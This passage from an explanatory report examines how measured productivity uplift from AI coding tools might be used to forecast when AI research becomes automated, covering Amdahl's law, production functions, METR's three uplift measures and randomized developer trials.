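# Forecasting the automation of AI research from the productivity gains of today's AI tools

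## The forecast and the four claims it rests on

AI research and development ("AI research" in this report) is the engineering, experiments and decisions that produce better AI systems. Staff at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use AI tools for much of this work, especially writing code, and the companies aim to automate all of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in 2025 thought one was "a few years away". The date also matters outside the companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, gives two reasons for concern: people would understand and control less of the research, and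 they would have less time to respond to each new capability.

One way to forecast when AI research will be automated starts from the tools already in use. If AI makes AI researchers measurably faster today, the size of that gain may show how much of the work AI can already do, and its growth may show how quickly AI is becoming able to do the rest. The gain is usually called uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a worker's productivity. An uplift of 2x means a worker is twice as productive with the tools as without them. There are several kinds of uplift because people change which tasks they do once AI is available, as METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out.

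### Epoch AI's interviews of 2024

An early argument for watching productivity came from researchers themselves. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spent about an hour interviewing each of eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI. Four had helped to build large language models at leading companies or open-source projects. Owen asked what their work consisted of, what AI would take over within five years, and what they thought of two tests for AI agents, systems that carry out a task on their own. One test required the agent to replace a component of a language model with a leaner variant, retrain the model and measure the result. The other required it to find a timing error in code for graphics processors.

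Six of the eight thought that an agent able to do one or both kinds of task would substantially affect their work, for example by taking over at least half of their hours. But when Owen asked how they would design a project to detect AI speeding up AI research, five suggested measuring the productivity of researchers who use AI tools, rather than testing autonomous agents. The AI that engineers used in 2024 mostly assisted them by completing lines of code or searching technical documentation. Three participants were particularly worried that tests of agents working alone would fail to track this partial automation.

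The two participants who expected rapid automation wanted agent tests, and the two who expected little of it pressed hardest for productivity studies. One of the doubters thought that AI could improve productivity by 20 to 50% at the very most as a complement to labor, but that there might be a sudden acceleration once AI became a substitute for labor. This would make automation harder to forecast from productivity, because the measured gains from AI assistants could stay small until shortly before agents took over.

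Eight interviews from August 2024 are weak evidence, and the tools have changed since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and found that half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A productivity study today therefore measures the effect of agents as well as assistants, which weakens the contrast the interviewees relied on.

A second argument for productivity measurements, which has held up better, is that benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems for AI systems, leave out the difficulties of real work. Becker, Rush and colleagues note in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that tasks in benchmarks and laboratory experiments are typically self-contained, need little background knowledge and are scored automatically. In real projects, someone has to learn the code base,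 explain the job to the tool and check its output. All four participants who raised reliability with Owen said that the time spent checking an unreliable system's work can cancel the benefit. A well-run productivity measurement includes that time, unlike a benchmark score. Chan and colleagues also find it unclear how far improvements in benchmark results translate into productivity, and add that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas.

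### From monitoring to forecasting

Owen proposed productivity measurements as a baseline, so that a later acceleration would stand out, but none of this earlier work was a forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, uses uplift as an input to a model that forecasts when AI will automate AI research.

The METR note uses uplift because of dissatisfaction with the alternative input, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. In the more elaborate AI Futures Model, changing one assumption about how time horizons grow could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The METR note argues that even rough estimates of uplift could give a much narrower range. The note does not yet show this, because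 its starting values are educated guesses based on other models and on asking around.

The reasoning from a measured gain to a date has four steps, and any of them could fail while the others held:

1. Researchers can measure the gain. There is a true figure for how much AI tools raise productivity in AI research, and trials, surveys or company records can get near it.
2. The gain converts into faster AI progress by a roughly known relation. If staff are twice as productive, something definite follows for the pace at which AI systems improve.
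3. The size of the gain shows how much work is left to humans. A large uplift means that the systems already do most of the job.
4. The gain will continue to grow as systems become more capable, along a path regular enough to extend.

The example of an imaginary company connects the four claims. The company finds that its researchers are twice as productive with AI as without it, and it wants to know when it will no longer need them.

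### Measuring the gain: trials and confidence intervals

The company cannot observe the same person doing the same task for the first time both with and without AI. A randomized trial assigns tasks at random to be done with or without AI, so the two groups of tasks differ systematically only in the tools used. Becker and colleagues, for instance, had developers list real tasks from their own projects, then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether each task would be done with AI.

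Chance can still put harder tasks on one side, so trials report a confidence interval. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95 of every 100 intervals calculated at the 95% level would contain the true effect. Suppose the company's trial shows that AI cuts working time by 50%, with a 95% interval from 20% to 70%. A 50% cut is an uplift of 2x. At the ends of the interval, tasks take 80% or 30% of the original time, which is an uplift of 1.25x or 3.3x, and a forecast that starts from 2x is subject to that whole range of uncertainty.

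Trials are also expensive. The METR note lists trials as one way to set the starting value of its model, along with asking employees about their own uplift and grading transcripts of realistic coding sessions.

### Converting the gain: production functions

Faster researchers do not necessarily mean faster AI progress. The forum post *Four views of AI automation* distinguishes four levels at which to look for acceleration, the model, the researcher, the laboratory and the economy, and argues for the laboratory. A researcher's extra output goes into better models and only rarely makes that researcher faster directly, whereas a laboratory can identify its bottlenecks and move people and money to them.

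Economists handle the step from inputs to output with a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of its inputs. For AI research the two main inputs are labor, L, and computing power, C, which the experiments consume. The simplest common form is the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$R = L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}$$

Here R is research output and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of labor. This example uses α = 0.3. If the imaginary company's 2x uplift is equivalent to doubling its staff, and computing power stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23. This is a research speed-up (a faster pace of algorithmic progress) of 23%. To double research output through labor alone, the company would need a tenfold increase in labor.

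Under Cobb-Douglas, more labor always helps, however scarce computing power is. The CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, drops that assumption:

$$R = \left(a L^{\rho} + (1-a) C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

As before, a is the weight on labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 (ρ = 0), the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. As σ approaches zero, output comes to depend only on the scarcer input, much as a second driver adds nothing to a firm with one truck. The table gives research output as a multiple of its starting level when labor grows but computing power stays fixed, with a = 0.3 throughout.

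| Elasticity σ | ρ | Labor ×2 | Labor ×10 | Labor ×100 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 1.23 | 2.0 | 4.0 | no ceiling |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 1.22 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| 0.33 | −2 | 1.14 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The three rows give similar results for a doubling of labor. For a hundredfold increase, research runs four times as fast in one row, while in another it speeds up by a fifth and then gets no faster. This is a serious problem for the forecast, because its result depends on the choice of formula when gains are large, and experience with modest gains can do little to show which formula is right.

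The dispute between the two forecasting models is partly about this choice. The AI Futures Model has a central estimate of −0.15 for ρ. One of its developers objected to Cobb-Douglas because it implies that unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. METR's simpler model keeps Cobb-Douglas, partly on the grounds that the ratio of effective labor to computing power shifts only 10- to 100-fold over the period in question, which is too little to affect the results much. The first two rows of the table support this argument for a tenfold shift (2.0 against 1.8), but less well for a hundredfold shift (4.0 against 2.9).

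### What is left to humans: Amdahl's law

To get from the size of a gain to the amount of work remaining, forecasters borrow a rule from computer science. Amdahl's law gives the effect on a whole job of speeding up one part of it. If a fraction f of the original working time goes s times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole goes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose 80% of a researcher's work goes 5 times faster. Of every 100 hours, 80 shrink to 16 and the other 20 stay the same. The whole job then takes 36 hours, which is 2.8 times faster. Even if the 80 hours shrank to nothing, the other 20 would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 5.

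The METR model uses that upper limit, 1/(1−f). It assumes that once AI can do a task, it does it so much faster than people that the time it takes is negligible. Solving the formula for f converts an uplift into the share of work that is automated. The imaginary company's 2x uplift means that AI does half the work, while 10x would mean 90% and 100x would mean 99%.

The backward step is only as reliable as the assumption, because different ways of working can produce the same uplift. The researcher above, with an uplift of 2.8x, perhaps still supervises every task and only gets through four-fifths of them faster. The uplift would also be 2.8x if AI did 64% of the work instantly and alone, or if every task went 2.8 times faster with a person in charge of each. The share of work that needs no human could therefore be anything from none to nearly two-thirds.

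Amdahl's law also holds the mix of tasks fixed, so it gives the uplift on old tasks, which is how much faster AI makes the work that people would have done without it. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, so that more of one never makes up for less of another. If the elasticity were one, and the researcher shifted effort accordingly, the same fivefold speed-up on 80% of the work would multiply output by 3.6 instead of 2.8.

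### Continued growth

Even if the company knows its uplift and its production function, and has correctly inferred that AI does half the work, it still needs a rule for how that share grows before it can forecast a date. The METR model assumes that as algorithms improve and computing power expands, the automated share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe considered several other paths. Some expected a modest early boost, say 20%, to compound to 10x, 100x and beyond, as each round of automation sped up the next. Automation could also advance while capability improvements became too hard to find for the process to sustain itself. In a third scenario, based on Amdahl's law, AI would take over coding and experiments, and progress would then be limited by the parts of research it cannot do, such as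 devising whole research programs. The work itself might also expand, with researchers repeatedly finding that further progress needs some new human contribution.

Rising uplift over the next year or two would be compatible with all of these. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. Those who expect fast progress can blame a persistent bottleneck on poor software tools that someone will soon fix. Those who expect a plateau can explain progress in automation by saying that the tasks automated so far were the easiest to specify and check.

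## What a productivity gain can mean

The imaginary company's 2x uplift could mean several things. AI changes which tasks people do, so a comparison of working time with and without AI depends on whether the company times the tasks its staff did before or the tasks they do now. Neither comparison measures how much more valuable the work has become.

### METR's three measures

In May 2026 METR separated three measures of uplift. "Old tasks" are what a person would do in a typical day if AI were unavailable. "New tasks" are what the person chooses to do knowing AI is available, whether or not they use it for a given task.

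- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Value uplift is the value of what the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they produced before, allowing for the change of tasks.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base). Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and so produces twice as many pull requests.

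| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

The uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%, and the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. Calculating value uplift requires a rule for what the work is worth. METR uses the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. Under this rule, the engineer does best by splitting time equally between the two, both before and after. The old day is worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new day √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a gain of 41%.

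### Why value lies between the other two

Under some assumptions the three measures always come out in this order:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \;\leq\; \text{value uplift} \;\leq\; \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, state the general case. Let task j take $t_j^0$ hours without AI and $t_j^1$ with it, and let the person do it $x_j^0$ times before AI and $x_j^1$ times after. Then

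$$\text{old} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^0}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^0}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)}, \qquad \text{new} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^1}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^1}$$

where u is whatever the person is trying to maximize, such as profit or the number of papers produced.

The uplift on old tasks is a lower limit on the uplift in value, because the engineer could have used the time saved to do more of the old tasks. With AI, those tasks take six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of each, or 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests. That day would be worth 5.33, a third more than before. The engineer prefers 4 documents and 8 pull requests, which must therefore be worth at least as much.

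The upper limit comes from what the engineer could have done before AI. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours then. Dividing them by 1.5 to fit an eight-hour day leaves 2⅔ documents and 5⅓ pull requests, worth 3.77. The engineer could have done that work but chose the old tasks, which were worth 4. The new day is worth exactly 1.5 times 3.77, so it cannot be worth more than 1.5 times the old day's 4.

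Economists have long used the same result for the cost of living, with prices in place of hours. METR credits it to Konüs (1924). When some prices fall, a household buys more of the goods that have become cheaper. The fall in the cost of its old shopping basket understates how much better off it is, while the fall in the cost of its new basket overstates it.

The limits are close together in the first example because AI only halves the time needed for one type of task. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour after. The engineer used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now produces 4 of each, which would take 24 hours without AI. The last row of the table extends METR's method to a speed-up of 20x.

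| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5x | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| 20x | +90% | +347% | +950% |

In this example, the uplift on old tasks cannot reach 2x (+100%), because documents took half of the old day. The uplift on new tasks has no upper limit. The choice of measure therefore matters more as AI tools improve, and a trend in one measure is weak evidence of the trend in another.

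Forecasters need value uplift, the closest of these measures to extra useful labor, to convert a gain into faster research. They need the uplift on old tasks to infer the share of work automated using Amdahl's law. In the fivefold case, the uplift on old tasks is 1.67x, which correctly implies that AI saves 40% of the old working time. Someone who used the 3x uplift on new tasks instead would wrongly conclude that AI had taken over 67% of the work.

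### When the ordering fails

The argument about options turned down holds only if people choose well. METR assumes that people divide their time to maximize some objective and know how much AI helps with each task. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents rather than pull requests, and now writes 7 documents and 2 pull requests a day. The uplift on old tasks is still 33%. The new tasks would take nine hours by hand and take eight with AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12.5%, which is now lower than the uplift on old tasks instead of higher. The value of the day falls by 6%, from 4 to 3.74.

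METR lists other reasons why the ordering might fail in practice. People may use AI where it does not yet save time because they want to learn or expect the AI to improve. Employers also find it hard to reward staff for maximizing their productivity, and there is no standard way to divide a job into tasks. Kwa (2026), who estimates uplift from an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic, adds that writing code with AI is often more fun than it used to be, so people may do more of it than the research needs.

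The proof also assumes that doing twice as much of every task is worth twice as much, which is doubtful for a team that needs only a limited number of pull requests. Cunningham and Whitfill offer a version of value uplift that measures how many times longer a person would need to produce something equally valuable without AI. People then only have to judge whether two sets of work are equally valuable, although without the doubling assumption their answer depends on how much value they have to match. METR used a question of this kind in its survey of technical workers, who reported median gains of 1.4x to 2x in value, compared with 3x in speed.

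### Cadillac tasks

The gap between value and time saved is widest for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which compares language models to a change that lowers the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota and leaves other car prices the same. Someone who would otherwise have bought the Toyota is better off, but by less than the fall in the Cadillac's price.

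Suppose an interactive dashboard takes 40 hours to build by hand and one hour with AI. A researcher who never built one by hand presumably thought it was worth less than 40 hours of other work. Building one now indicates that the researcher thinks it is worth at least one hour. The uplift on new tasks counts the dashboard as 40 hours of work, the top of that range. If people did almost none of a task before AI and now do a lot of it, the overstatement can be arbitrarily large.

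*Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app on the first attempt. Months of work had become minutes, which can feel like an enormous gain. But he had done essentially no personal software development before, which is evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the time they used to take. Kwa gives similar examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. He also points out that such work has some minimum value. Most of his colleagues get a speed-up of less than 25x on it, so a task that would have taken an hour by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of their core coding.

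Cunningham's example of literature reviews shows how much the measures can differ. He supposes he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. His new tasks would then take almost 16 hours without AI, an uplift of 99%. If he also spent five minutes a day on reviews before AI, the uplift on old tasks is 1%, since five minutes is about 1% of the day. Spending the same share of time on reviews with and without AI corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one, and on that assumption his value uplift is about 5%.

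Many published figures for time saved are the "new tasks" kind, because the researchers start from a record of what people did with AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), for instance, divides the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it, for each person on each day. Epoch AI treats its estimates of time saved on engineers' code as an upper limit, because engineers without AI would build less or differently. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times more productive while national productivity statistics show only modest growth.

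### Greenblatt's measures for a whole company

METR's definitions start from one person's working day, but the forecast is about companies. Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026) sets out four notions of uplift for a whole company. He was responding to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The system card, which is the report a developer publishes with a new model, gave a productivity uplift of 4x without making clear what the figure meant.

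An example shows how the notions differ. Suppose that staff at the imaginary company have always spent 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else. AI now makes them four times as fast at code and no faster at the rest. The value of their work is the square root of the product of their code output and their other output. AI writes 90% of the lines the company adds to its code base. Each doubling of the workforce would raise the value of its work by only 50%, because people duplicate effort and wait for one another.

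| Notion | Question for the company | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would all staff have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are now? | 2x |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times more staff of the same quality, without AI, would be as useful? | 3.3x |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | 2.5x |
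| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the lines of code does AI write? | 90% |

With AI, the company produces four times as much code and the same amount of other work, which doubles the value. Doing everything twice as fast would also double the value, so the serial labor acceleration is 2x. If each doubling of the workforce raises value by 50%, the company would need 3.3 times as many people to double value by hiring. Without AI, last week's code would have taken each person 80 hours and the other work 20, so 40 hours of work would have taken 100. METR's uplift on old tasks would be 1.6x, because the original 40 hours of work now take 25.

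Serial labor acceleration is in effect value uplift measured in time, for a company rather than a person. Current work acceleration is the uplift on new tasks. Parallel labor acceleration gives a higher number for the same benefit because, as Greenblatt stresses, extra people are much less useful than the same people working faster. A company that reported a 3.3x gain in equivalent headcount would sound further ahead than one that reported a 2x gain in speed, although the two might be in the same position.

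The choice of definition greatly affects Greenblatt's forecast. He roughly guessed that Anthropic's serial labor acceleration was about 1.55x. If he came to believe it was 4x, he would tentatively cut his median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder from 4 years to 1.3. He would not make that change for a 4x current work acceleration, because that could come largely from Cadillac tasks.

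The share of work done by AI is the hardest of the four to interpret. Under Amdahl's law, a 90% share would mean a 10x uplift only if it were a share of the old working time, but a count of lines measures the new output. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, Greenblatt guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, since AI lets people generate large amounts of low-value code with little effort. The share also depends on which code is counted. He estimated that AI wrote nearer 50% of the lines merged into Anthropic's code base, and probably closer to 90% of all code if every script that had been at all useful was included.

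A reader of that post expected a gain of at least 4x. The reader argued that good companies hold developers responsible for the code they submit, so a gain below 2x would mean that the code's quality had collapsed. This argument leaves out the importance of the code, which can be correct, well written and properly reviewed and still do something the company hardly needed. The imaginary company has 90% AI-written code and a serial labor acceleration of 2x without any fall in quality.

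Serial labor acceleration is hard to measure because nobody can observe a company whose staff work at double speed without AI. Another objection was raised to Greenblatt's definition in an earlier post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. Companies now use AI models to generate training data and to grade answers during training. If faster staff could not build today's reasoning models at all without that help, the definition would imply that AI was already providing a very large acceleration, even when it was a poor assistant. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees do or might otherwise do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. The objector then pointed out that this narrower definition would miss the effect if AI transformed research through work that no employee would ever have done, such as mass-producing training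 environments.

### A test case: Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, tried to use the time AI saves on individual tasks to estimate its effect on US economic output. They had the chatbot Claude review 100,000 of its conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with AI. By Claude's estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%, a 5x speed-up.

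They then sorted the conversations into the task categories of O*NET, a catalog of what people do in each US occupation. They weighted each category by its share of working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of total wages. Categories that did not appear in the conversations counted as having no gain. They calculated that labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year if the whole economy adopted the AI of 2025 over ten years.

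In METR's calculation, people regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages, and those tasks go five times faster. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 (1.61) gives about 0.177, and METR states the gain in output as around 17%. In an earlier draft, Cunningham put the share at about 25%, used a simpler formula and got about 20%.

The multiplication rests on Hulten's theorem. In a competitive economy without distortions, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by the size of the gain times the activity's weight, which is the value of its output relative to GDP. For labor productivity, Tamkin and McCrory use shares of the wage bill as weights:

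$$\Delta \ln(\text{output per worker}) \approx \sum_j s_j \,\ln\frac{t_j^0}{t_j^1}$$

where $s_j$ is the share of task j. The theorem is useful because it does not require anyone to know how easily one task replaces another. When people have already divided their time well, the last hour is worth about the same in every activity, so moving a few hours around adds almost nothing.

This holds only while the gains are small. Cunningham calculated how much output would increase for different elasticities of substitution between the tasks that AI speeds up and other tasks.

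| Elasticity | 1.1x faster on 50% of time before AI | 5x faster on 10% of time before AI | 5x faster on 10% of time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 40.0% | 8.7% |

The elasticity hardly matters for a 10% speed-up. For a fivefold speed-up, the overall productivity gain ranges from 8.7% to 40%. Whether a higher elasticity raises or lowers that gain depends on whether the activity took up 10% of working time before or after people had AI. Applying Hulten's formula to such a large change means assuming an elasticity of one, that is, that people spend the same share of their time on each activity as before.

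METR thinks Tamkin and McCrory's estimate probably overstates value uplift, although one might expect it to be a lower limit because it weights the gains by the old mix of tasks. METR argues that each O*NET category contains many tasks, and that the fivefold speed-up comes from the particular tasks people brought to Claude. Within the category of writing memos and letters, for example, people may have moved toward the kind of memo that Claude drafts well. The share of time spent on the category could stay constant, as the formula requires, while the tasks inside it changed completely.

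If Claude gives a fivefold speed-up on only a quarter of the work people used to do in the affected categories, and none on the rest, the gain falls from 0.177 to about 0.04, or 4%. Every conversation in the sample could still show a fivefold speed-up, because people don't use Claude for the rest of the work. METR concludes that with enough substitution within the categories, an arbitrarily large speed-up in the conversations is compatible with an arbitrarily small gain in value.

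Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge part of this. They assume that their time estimates are reliable averages across all instances of a task, and they note that people probably bring Claude the tasks where they expect it to help most. They also cannot see the time users spend checking and correcting the output after a conversation ends. These problems all push the estimate up, while counting unobserved tasks as zero and leaving out future models push it down. METR's objection removes the reason for treating 17% as a minimum, though it does not show that the true figure is lower.

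Chat logs alone cannot show how much people have changed their tasks. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or adding an artificial delay to each task and seeing which ones they drop. Randomized trials have a similar problem, because developers who already rely on AI will list different tasks for a trial than those who do not. METR thinks the tasks in its two 2025 trials plausibly fell somewhere between the old mix of tasks and the new one.

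## Time saved in randomized trials

In both of METR's 2025 trials, developers had to list their tasks before they learned which ones they could do with AI, and the trials measured how long each listed task took. Writing wordier code or splitting work into more pull requests therefore could not make developers look more productive.

### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

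Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and split larger jobs into pieces of at most two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on it. On 136 tasks they could use any AI tool, or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 tasks they had to work without generative AI. They usually recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after another developer had reviewed the work.

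To allow for differences in difficulty, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

$$\ln T_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \delta \ln F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

T is the time task i took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it was not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The estimated percentage change in time due to AI, e^β − 1, was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Dividing the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it would have given +34%, because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder.

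A 19% increase in time is an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. Under the formula in METR's forecasting model, that uplift means AI has automated −19% of the work. This figure is meaningless because the formula doesn't account for time people lose by using AI.

The interval may also be too narrow as a guide to other developers. The calculation treats the 246 tasks as independent, but they came from only 16 people, and AI may help some people much more than others.

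### Believed and measured speed

The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with average predictions of a 39% cut from 34 economists and a 38% cut from 54 machine learning specialists.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed up or slow down their work.

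Nate Rush, one of the researchers, says in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the gap. Ease may be part of the explanation, since some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. The screen recordings also show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, reviewing output, waiting and doing nothing visible. Time spent this way may feel shorter than time spent writing code.

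If the imaginary company had asked these developers about their uplift, it would have recorded 1.25x instead of the measured 0.84x, an overestimate of about half. Even experienced people can think a tool speeds them up when it slows them down. The ratio between the two figures cannot serve as a standard correction for self-reports, because it comes from one small group using tools that have since changed.

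### Why the tasks took longer

Since the developers were free to ignore the AI, explaining a slowdown also means explaining why they kept using it. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, the first being this over-optimism.

The others concern the work itself. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, where they needed the least help. The tools performed poorly on large, complex projects. They were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and solved it by hand. Finally, the tools had no access to knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why a particular line had to stay for compatibility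 with older data.

The researchers found evidence against several simpler explanations. Developers mostly used the best models then available, and they broke the ban on AI in only 3 of 54 recordings. Timing the tasks from the recordings instead of self-reports gave almost the same slowdown. Inexperience with Cursor is harder to rule out. The slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use, but the one developer with more experience than that worked faster with AI. These subgroup comparisons rest on small numbers, and Becker and colleagues call them speculative.

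The paper reporting the trial also warns against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time. AI research includes work that resembles the trial's, such as maintaining a company's main training code, and work that doesn't, such as writing a script for a single experiment. The trial left out design discussions and the review of other people's code.

Becker and colleagues also expected better tools to change the outcome. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution to tasks on several of these projects, but it left out required documentation and tests.

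### Earlier company trials

Trials before METR's had generally found productivity gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarizes an experiment with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, and three field experiments by Cui and colleagues. Engineering Enablement's *How much does AI impact development speed?* describes Google's trial, in which engineers did one complex task with or without three AI features.

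| Trial | Participants | What the researchers measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, 2023 | Developers writing a simple web server | Time to finish the set task | 55.8% faster |
| Google, 2024 | 96 engineers | Time to finish the set task | 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues, three companies | 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm | Number of pull requests | 26% more |
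| METR, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Time to finish their own tasks | 19% slower |

These results conflict with METR's less than they seem to. Becker and colleagues note that a basic web server is unlike most professional software work and probably close to examples in the AI's training data. Counts of pull requests can rise when people split the same work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues also found larger gains among less experienced developers, which fits METR's finding that familiarity with the work reduces the benefit. The older trials are now mainly of historical interest because they tested code-completion assistants rather than agents.

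None of these trials tested scientific research. A 2024 paper by an MIT economist appeared to do so, but MIT disowned it in 2025, so its figures cannot serve as evidence about research work. According to The Decoder's *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams*, the paper described a company with over 1,000 researchers, where teams using an AI tool developed 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents.

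### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had come into wider use. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

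| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift | Interval as uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

Both later intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain either result. The returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up, but the ten who agreed to return may differ from the six who did not. TFD (2026) pooled both groups in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% reduction in time.

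METR (2026) considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. A growing share of developers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI, even though METR paid them and let them choose their tasks. The trial therefore lost the developers who expected the most from the tools.

Of the developers who did join the trial, 30% to 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The share of tasks they withheld is unknown. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

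METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more, but both changed between the trials, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much each contributed.

Hours also became harder to count, because developers now often start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait. If a developer spends one hour on two tasks running side by side and reports an hour for each, the trial records twice the actual labor. If the developer forgets to count time spent supervising an agent, the trial records too little.

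Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This makes the random comparison less reliable. If people abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the no-AI tasks they finish are shorter, and AI appears to save less time than it does.

### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

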